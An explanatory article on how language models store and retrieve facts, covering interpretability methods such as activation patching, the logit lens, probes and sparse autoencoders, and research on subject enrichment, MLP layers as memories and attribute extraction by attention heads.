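# How language models recall facts and why recall fails

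## What it means for a language model to recall a fact, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, until those probabilities fit a very large collection of text. This process stores a lot of information about people, places and things in the weights, so the model can complete many factual sentences without using a search engine or reference document. Researchers call this factual recall.

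The same model will also complete sentences about things that do not exist. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, the sentence "Mount Cook, the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps, rises to". Phi-2 continued with 3,724 metres, which is correct. When Tuomi replaced Mount Cook with the invented Mount Silverhorn, Phi-2 gave a height of about 2,800 metres. The probabilities looked almost equally confident in both cases. Their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread over the candidates, was 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one.

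Both answers are fluent because training favours any plausible continuation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed this with "Pickleball" when it ran as a plain text predictor, outside its usual chat format. Sentences of this shape nearly always end in the name of a sport, so a sport is the best continuation even if the model has no information about the person. Similarly, a height follows "rises to" whether or not the mountain exists. A model can also recall a wrong answer about a real subject, because its weights store whatever associations training produced, including wrong ones (Beckmann, 2026, *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*).

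### From text to a probability for each word

Most current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or fragments of words). The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 used in much of the research on recall has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, another common choice, has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

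A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it. If x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, then

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). The running sum is the residual stream. Beckmann compares it to a bank of sliders, each standing for some property, which successive components push up or down. The values at any point inside the model are its activations.

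Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to mix information from those positions into the current vector. Heads cannot read from later positions, so the vector at "Cook" in the example above cannot contain information from "rises to".

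The MLP layer works on each position separately. In its basic form it computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. One can read W₁ as a set of tests for patterns in x, and W₂ as the vectors the layer adds when those tests succeed. In Beckmann's idealised case, the layer detects a pattern for "Michael Jordan" and adds a direction for "plays basketball".

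After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-J). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model makes a prediction at every position, but the next token comes from the prediction at the last one. To write a longer answer, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

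### Subject, relation and attribute

Experiments on recall mostly use facts with the same three-part structure. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple. The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to predict the attribute as the next token. That token is often only the start of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

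The format suits experiments because a researcher can follow the probability of a single token, but it leaves a good deal out. It doesn't specify when a fact is true. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the answer "Germany", more than two years after Merkel left office. This doesn't affect their point, but an experiment that scores "Germany" as correct measures an association in the training text, not the present state of the world. Other questions have many right answers, such as "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy", which Lindsey and colleagues put to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some knowledge also takes a paragraph to state, such as a biography of Michael Jordan, which is Beckmann's example. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that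 most current methods for tracing a computation explain one generated token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to explain.

Geva and colleagues also kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each of their two models. Their results therefore describe only successful recall.

### Kinds of false answer

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that lacks support in the text supplied to it. A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in the model's knowledge with a plausible guess. The word comes from neurology, where it refers to false memories that a patient reports without intending to deceive. The height a model gives for Mount Silverhorn is a confabulation. If a model that can usually give the height of Mount Cook gave a wrong one because of a misleading phrase in the prompt, that would be a hallucination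 but not a confabulation, since the model had the information.

Errors in answering from a supplied document need separate treatment, because the answer is judged against the document rather than the world. If a user asks for a summary of a page about Mount Cook that does not mention its height, and the summary gives the height as 3,724 metres, the figure is true but unsupported. Answering from a document also draws on the supplied text rather than on facts learned in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two by training models on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. Such a model has no names to attach facts to, so it has to rely on the text that comes with the question.

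### Tools for looking inside

The most direct tool is activation patching, which replaces an activation (an internal vector) in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the overwritten activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest. Causal tracing, a well-known variant, corrupts the subject's name and then restores single activations to find which ones bring back the right answer.

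The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum reveals components that handle the landmark, but not those that handle what both prompts share, such as being English sentences about places. Changing "the city of" to "the country of" would instead reveal the components that select which attribute to give.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to keep it. The tests can disagree if two heads each supply the answer, because restoring either is enough but corrupting only one changes nothing. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about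 70 per cent of what a disabled one had contributed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models of up to 6 billion weights, results can also change with how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the effect.

Researchers use attention knockout to trace where information travels between positions. Geva and colleagues block one position from attending to another by setting the relevant attention weights to zero over a span of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. With "Beats Music is owned by", they might block the last position from attending to the positions of "Beats Music". A sharp fall in the probability of "Apple" means that information the answer depends on passes directly between those positions in those layers. If the probability doesn't change, the information may have moved earlier or through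 another position.

The logit lens reads an intermediate vector without changing the model. It multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped at that layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues applied it to the vector at the end of the name "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, and found "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark" near the top. The top tokens are often less informative. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the lens gave the same common words ("not", "more", "made") in middle layers for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting one vector from the other before applying the lens brought out "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks the information, because the vector may hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix does not turn into a recognisable token.

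A linear probe can detect such information if the researcher has labelled examples. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction. Tuomi trained one to separate food nouns such as "steak" and "burger" from animal nouns such as "poodle" and "kitten", then applied it to the word "dog" in the same two phrases. In each of three models, the probe gave "hot dog" a probability of at least 0.99 of being food and "cold dog" a probability of 0.01 or less. In one of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the subtracted lens had found no clear food word at that position.

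A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled data, to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. A penalty during training keeps most of these directions inactive on any one input. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it afterward by looking at the text that activates it. They study features instead of single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis.

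Lindsey and colleagues used features from a related network, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed a group of features for Texas and activated a group for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state is an intermediate step in the computation, but Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) substituted such features for the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model, and the result matched the original's most likely next token on half of a set of test prompts.

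Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, or removes one, while the model runs. Researchers often find the direction by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference. Tuomi built one from literal and metaphorical uses of "cold" and added it while Phi-2 processed a passage about a chilly reception at a party, which changed the model's continuation of "The atmosphere was" to "below freezing". Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another, and that even successful steering may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

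### Information that is present and information that is used

The logit lens and the probe show that information is present in an activation, but not that the rest of the model uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that a model did not need for its task. To show that a model uses the information, researchers need an intervention such as patching, knockout or steering.

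*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the difference between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's output, using a task in which the model verifies factual statements. The paper split the model's activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked each feature by how much a probe relied on it and how sensitive the model's output was to it. Removing the features that ranked high on both measures changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Activations can also affect a model's answer when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes recovered little of the count from middle-layer activations that changed the answer when patched, but read it easily from final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer.

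The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. If removing information has no effect, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. If inserting a vector has a large effect, part of that effect may come from forcing the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. An intervention is still stronger evidence than a probe that the model uses the information, and the evidence is strongest when a small change produces the specific result that researchers predicted.

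For some purposes, it is enough that a signal is present in the model. A detector of false answers, for example, only has to separate them from correct ones, whether or not the model uses the signal itself. Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random false answer above a random correct one. For example, a detector might score two false answers at 0.9 and 0.5, and three correct answers at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, the false answer scores higher in all but one (0.5 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

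An AUROC above 0.5 can come from something as simple as the length of a name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, compared the names of famous athletes with invented names of roughly the same length. The invented names were slightly longer, averaging 3.90 tokens against 3.19 in the smaller models. Counting tokens, without using the model's activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.681.

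## How a name comes to carry facts about its bearer

A single token of a name carries little information about the person. "Michael" could begin the name of a basketball player or a singer, and "Jordan" is also a country. A model has to combine the tokens before it can supply facts about the person, and it does this at the last token of the name. Attention heads in the first few layers copy information from the earlier tokens to that position. MLP layers then respond to the combination and add attributes such as a sport or a nationality to the residual stream there. This account comes from Geva and colleagues, who call the build-up of attributes subject enrichment.

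The last token has this role because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 by letting the end of the prompt attend to just one token of the name at a time. The model usually still made the same prediction when that was the last token, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent when it was the first or second-to-last.

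Most of the build-up seems to happen before the model has used the question. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words about ownership come after the name, so the vector at "Music" cannot depend on them. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the words about language come first and could influence what the model adds. However, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied how one model recalls which sport an athlete plays and found that the early layers were largely insensitive to text before the name. The model appears to add many facts at once, and later components select the one needed to complete the prompt.

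### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

The formula for an MLP layer, W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, is easier to interpret as a sum over neurons. Leaving out the constant b₂, the output is

m = Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x + bⱼ) vⱼ

where kⱼ is row j of W₁, vⱼ is column j of W₂, and kⱼ · x is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed reading each test kⱼ as a key and the vector vⱼ that goes with it as a value. The result of the test, after σ, is the neuron's activation, and it multiplies the value. A neuron can add more or less of its value, but it has only one value to add. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

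Suppose that attention has already gathered both parts of a name, and that x has an entry of 1 for each part that is present and 0 for every other. The first neuron adds the entries for "Michael" and "Jordan" and subtracts 1. The second does the same for "Babe" and "Ruth". If σ turns negative numbers into zero, the layer gives these results:

| Name | First neuron | Second neuron | Added to the vector |
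|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1, becomes 0 | basketball |
| Babe Ruth | 0 + 0 − 1, becomes 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | baseball |
| Keith Jordan | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1, becomes 0 | nothing |

Because of the subtraction, one matching part is not enough. The example gives each person a whole neuron, but real models don't have to. Beckmann notes that the mechanism also works if the pattern for a name is a direction spread over many neurons.

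The sum is only the formula rewritten, so it holds for every MLP layer, including one that stores no facts. Beckmann similarly notes that one can read any matrix multiplication either as combining inputs into a pattern or as retrieving stored vectors. Beckmann suggests telling the two apart by measuring how much of the total weight behind an output feature comes from a single input feature, but leaves the test to future work. Showing that MLP layers store facts therefore requires evidence that the keys respond to names and that the values carry information about the names' bearers.

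Geva and colleagues looked for such values in GPT-2 by applying the logit lens to the vectors that contributed most at the end of a name. For Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 added a vector whose top tokens included "violin", "rehearsal", "opera" and "composer". For Beats Music, the top tokens for a neuron in layer 20 included "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod". They found these cases by hand and did not measure how common they are. The Bernstein tokens would fit almost any classical musician, so at least some of the values represent topics that many subjects share.

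### Measuring enrichment in GPT-2 and GPT-J

To measure enrichment over many subjects, Geva and colleagues built a list of words connected with each one. They retrieved 100 paragraphs per subject from English Wikipedia and kept those with the exact name in the text or a title. After they removed common words and very short tokens, about 1,150 tokens per subject remained for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J. They applied the logit lens to the vector at the last token of the name and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 that appear on the subject's list.

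Each list covers about 2 per cent of the vocabulary, so about 2 per cent of tokens drawn at random would be on it. In both models the rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. It was much lower at the first token of the name, at the token after the name and at the end of the prompt. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 25 were mostly generic ("Jr", "Sr", "era"). By layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

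Little of this information comes from the tokens' starting vectors. When Geva and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of a name's tokens, the attributes rate was 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. They then zeroed the output of either the MLP layers or the attention layers at the last token of the name, for ten layers in a row. The rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88 per cent without the early MLP layers, but by less than 30 per cent without attention.

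The attributes rate is a loose measure, because a word that occurs near a name on Wikipedia may not describe the name's bearer. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also less accurate in early layers, which could make the rate appear to rise more than it does. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, since the rate keeps rising in the last layers, where the lens is most accurate.

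Geva and colleagues used patching to test whether later layers need the enriched vector. They counted an extraction when at least one attention layer produced an output at the end of the prompt whose top token was the model's final answer. This happened in 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts. They then gave the attention layers an outdated copy of the name's vectors, taken from the input or from layer 1, 5, 10 or 20, which cut the share of prompts with an extraction by up to half. Outdated vectors for the other words had less effect, so the name takes longer to process than the rest of the prompt. Much of the benefit of enrichment came from the first layer alone, though, and about half of the extractions remained under even the most damaging patch, so many answers do not depend on full enrichment.

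### Looking up athletes in Pythia 2.8B

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how the MLP layers carry out the lookup. They chose Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Sports are a convenient subject because a name gives only weak clues to which sport an athlete plays, so the model has to have memorised each athlete.

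Nanda and colleagues first removed every part of the model that was not needed for the task. For names of two tokens, the first two attention layers fetch the vector of the first token and add it to that of the second. The sum then passes through MLP layers 2 to 6, after which a linear probe can read off the athlete's sport. This reduced network gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. They compare its output to a token embedding, the fixed vector that represents a single token, except that this output represents a whole name. They expect models to recall other simple facts about named things in the same way, but describe this as speculation from one detailed case.

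Nanda and colleagues could not work out how the about 50,000 neurons in the five MLP layers produce the sport. They tested one hypothesis, that the lookup happens in a single step, as in the table above, with neurons that receive the two halves of a name separately and respond only to the right pair. They measured how much more strongly a neuron responded to Michael Jordan than its responses to names such as Keith Jordan and Michael Smith would predict. The neurons that wrote the sport did respond more strongly than predicted. But a good part of the extra response was already present in their input, before σ, so neurons in earlier layers must have begun to combine the names.

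Another hypothesis was that the first MLP layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code for any other name, and the remaining layers look up the sport for each code. Arbitrary codes would have no pattern related to sport that generalizes to new athletes, so a probe on those first layers should do no better than chance on athletes outside its training set. But the probe's accuracy on those athletes improved steadily through layers 2 to 4. Nanda and colleagues rejected the strict version of this hypothesis but could neither confirm nor rule out a looser one.

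In "Fact Finding: Attempting to Reverse-Engineer Factual Recall on the Neuron Level", Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to work out how a model's neurons look up which sport an athlete plays, and gave up after six to seven months of full-time work. They suggest that memorisation has little structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help with George Brett, who played baseball, so training does not favour tidy intermediate steps. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found these no easier to interpret. They acknowledge a weakness in their main study, which is that 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons that also serve many other purposes. They advise treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors it produces.

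### Whether single neurons are readable

Much of the field shared this pessimism about single neurons, but late in 2026 several researchers argued that it was overstated. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, since in many current models a neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which adds the opposite of its value. Uses that look unrelated often developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures come from preliminary audits whose results depend on what counts as one job.

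*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives the claim some support. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But they also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

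A small active share can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. These counts cover all of the model's processing at that token, so they do not show how many neurons take part in recalling one fact. The post also does not test the 90 per cent estimate.

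In the work most directly about facts, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with Nanda and colleagues, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

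These findings are compatible with the failure in Pythia because we can interpret a neuron that adds "basketball" from what it adds, even if no rule describes which athletes activate it. The "John" neuron is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where the model forms its answer, whereas Nanda and colleagues studied the early layers, where the model first recognises a name. To settle the matter, someone would have to apply the newer methods to those early layers and use the neurons' descriptions to predict individual athletes' sports.

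### Why many facts fit in few weights

Giving each fact its own neuron would be wasteful. Each neuron in GPT-3 has 12,288 input weights and as many output weights, so each fact would take up 24,576 weights. The model has 4.7 million neurons, and Nanda and colleagues guess that models like it have learned more facts than that.

An associative memory is a more economical design, because it stores all its facts in the same weights. To store a fact with key k and value v, it adds the matrix vkᵀ (every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k) to a weight matrix W. After n facts, multiplying W by the key of fact j gives

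Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

if every key has length 1. The sum runs over all the other facts and is unwanted interference. It stays small because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d. If the values are random too, the right answer scores about 1 and a wrong one typically about √n/d in either direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of GPT-J, and 100,000 facts, that is about 0.08. The interference only becomes as large as the signal when n approaches d², the number of weights in the matrix. The practical limit is lower, since the right answer has to beat every wrong one.

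Nichani and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random vectors for its subjects can store R relations for each of N subjects if the number of attention or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, N × R. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when training can also adjust the subjects' vectors.

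In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, the vector for a subject already contains the answers. Marie Curie's would have one block of numbers for "Warsaw", another for "physicist" and so on for each relation. The MLP layer only selects among these blocks. For a prompt about her occupation, it keeps the "physicist" block and sets the others to zero. The blocks can be short for the same reason that 12 binary digits are enough to number 4,096 attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a width of 6R log(N) + 1 is enough, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to the width. Every subject still needs its own vector, so the total number of weights is similar, but the MLP layer no longer has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

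If a trained model stores facts in its MLP weights, that layer should be useless for a new set of facts, and a linear probe should find no attributes in the subjects' vectors. If the vectors hold the facts, the probe should succeed and the same MLP layer should work for any facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trainable vectors, linear probes recovered the attributes almost perfectly whenever the model was wide enough. With frozen random vectors, the probes did no better than chance, and the model needed a width of at least 512 to learn 16 relations, compared with 128 for trainable vectors. The researchers then froze a trained model, invented new facts and rewrote only the subjects' vectors to encode them. The old MLP layer gave many correct answers about the new facts without retraining.

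When models were too narrow for their facts, most of their errors were another attribute of the right subject, such as Curie's birthplace when the question was about her occupation. With 16 relations and widths of 24 to 48, these mistakes made up 78 to 84 per cent of errors, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. In models with frozen vectors, they made up 39 per cent of errors, compared with 84 per cent in models of similar accuracy without frozen vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether large language models make the same error for the same reason.

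Questions with several steps are harder to answer with this kind of storage. For a model to answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass by selection alone, the vector for x would have to contain the answer to every two-step question, which takes R² blocks instead of R. Questions with k steps would take Rᵏ blocks. Alternatively, the model could use an MLP layer large enough to look up each step, with a width that grows with N × R. If the model writes down the wife's name first, it can start again from her vector, and R blocks per person are enough.

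For real language models the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token of names in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict the first token of an attribute. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right token comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and so on. At the best layer the score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. On a separate benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, limited to facts the models could already predict, the right token came first for 53 to 55 per cent of facts. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 14 to 18 per cent.

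The score for people was already 0.44 at the models' input. Some of that probably reflects clues in the name itself, such as a surname that suggests a nationality. The score rose further over the following layers and usually peaked between half and four-fifths of the way through the model. This fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues measured, and it suggests how both theories could apply to the same model. Most names have several tokens, so a language model has no ready-made vector for Marie Curie and must build one. The early MLP layers could build it by acting as an associative memory, and later components could then select from the result. In GPT-2 and GPT-J those later components are mostly attention heads, and Ravfogel and colleagues proved that selection can also work with one attention head for each relation and no MLP layer.

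## How the requested fact is selected and turned into an answer

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", enrichment puts the facts about Beats Music in the vector at "Music", but the model predicts the next word from the vector at "by". Attribute extraction is the step that moves "Apple" from "Music" to "by" and favours it over everything else the model has stored about the company. Attention heads carry out most of this step. Researchers understand fairly well when extraction happens, but less well how the words of the question influence it.

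### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information from each part of the prompt reaches the last position. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject's tokens or to the remaining tokens, which express the relation. Blocking the subject tokens reduced the probability of the answer most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the relation tokens reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore already has information about the relation when it receives information about the subject. In GPT-2, blocking the relation tokens in only one layer made no significant difference, so the relation information probably arrives over several layers.

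Part of the measured effect is unrelated to facts. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt usually lowers the probability of the answer substantially, whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40 per cent instead of 60, but the order of the two peaks stayed the same.

When a prompt states the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model could in principle begin to select the attribute while it is still processing the name. Geva and colleagues found that subject information reached the last position in the same range of layers whichever part came first. But blocking the relation words did more damage, and across more layers, when they came first. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first token, which in these prompts belongs to the relation.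 However, they tested the effect of the first token on all their prompts together, so the test doesn't rule out that an early relation also changes how the model processes the name.

### What the attention heads copy

The output of one attention head at the last position is

h = Σᵢ αᵢ M xᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector at position i, αᵢ is the attention weight that the last position gives to it, and M is a matrix of the head's own weights, which is the same for every prompt. The attention weights determine where the head reads, and M determines what it copies. Each attention weight depends on how well a query, computed from the vector at the last position, matches a key computed from xᵢ. This gives the relation a way to influence extraction. Once "owned by" has changed the vector at the last position, some heads may attend more strongly to "Music". Geva and colleagues describe extraction in these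 terms, as a query from the last position to the subject's vector.

The main evidence is the share of prompts with an extraction, in which an attention layer's top token is the model's final answer. This share was 77 per cent in GPT-J and 68 per cent in GPT-2, compared with only 41 and 31 per cent for the MLP layers. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention layers' share to 30 per cent, and blocking attention to the relation words reduced it to 32 per cent. The share was 44 per cent when the last position could attend only to itself and to the subject's last token, so these two positions hold much of the necessary information.

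The attention heads do more than pass on the top token of the subject's vector. When an attention layer ranked the attribute first, the logit lens ranked it about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. That rank is within the top 2 per cent of a 50,000-token vocabulary, but it still places hundreds of other tokens above the attribute. A few cases in which the attribute ranked far down the list could account for much of this average. The comparison also uses the output of a whole layer, so it does not show whether one head picks out the attribute or several heads each contribute part of the result.

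Some heads also store associations in their own weights. Geva and colleagues multiplied the starting vectors of single tokens by each head's matrix and listed the tokens that scored highest in the result. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another in layer 44 maps the "van" in Philippus van Limborch to "Amsterdam". In 30 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 and 39 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head linked a token of the subject to the answer in this way. Seven heads in GPT-2 each extracted the attribute for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their weights contain hundreds of such pairs. Some pairs are facts, such as Chicago and Illinois. Others are guesses based on the form of a name, such as "Sven" with Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. A model could use such a link to give a plausible nationality for someone it has no information about.

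### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined individual attention heads and found that the relation seldom works through the query. In their account, several components each raise the scores of many candidates, and the right answer scores highest because more components raise its score than any other candidate's.

Chughtai and colleagues measured this with direct logit attribution. The final vector is a sum and the unembedding matrix is a linear map, so one can calculate how much each component adds to a given token's score (apart from a rescaling step before the unembedding). They also split each head's contribution by the position it came from, which corresponds to taking the terms of the sum above one at a time. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they could tell how much of a head's contribution to "Italy" came from the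 name and how much from the words about countries. They studied 106 prompts of this form, covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B.

Some heads, called subject heads, took more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise the scores of the subject's attributes even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads draw mainly on the relation. They raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries, and these are roughly the same whatever the subject is. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many possible answers, without favouring the correct one. Excluding several components that lowered the correct answer's score, subject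 heads contributed 18 per cent of it, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent.

An invented example shows why adding works. Suppose that subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", that relation heads add 1.5 to "Italy", "France" and "Spain", and that these four are the only candidates:

| | Italy | Rome | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
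| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total score | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Only Italy gets contributions from both the subject heads and the relation heads. The subject heads alone would leave it tied with Rome, and the relation heads alone would leave it tied with the other two countries. Doubling all the scores would raise Italy's probability to 0.92, because softmax depends on the differences between scores. Raising some wrong candidates therefore does little harm, as long as the right one ends up well ahead.

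Pythia's top three tokens for the Colosseum prompt, "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", show traces of both kinds of contribution. Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is a city associated with it.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed the direct contribution of each group of components to the output. For prompts about countries, this raised the model's prediction error by 207 to 710 per cent, depending on the group. The relative importance of the groups differs between relations. For prompts about sports, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the error by only 17 per cent, while removing the MLP layers' contribution raised it by 483 per cent.

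They found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for facts about countries. One of these heads attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. So the mechanism that Geva and colleagues describe occurs in Pythia 2.8B, but it seems to play a small part in these prompts. Both results can hold because the summed output of a layer can rank "Apple" first even if no single head does.

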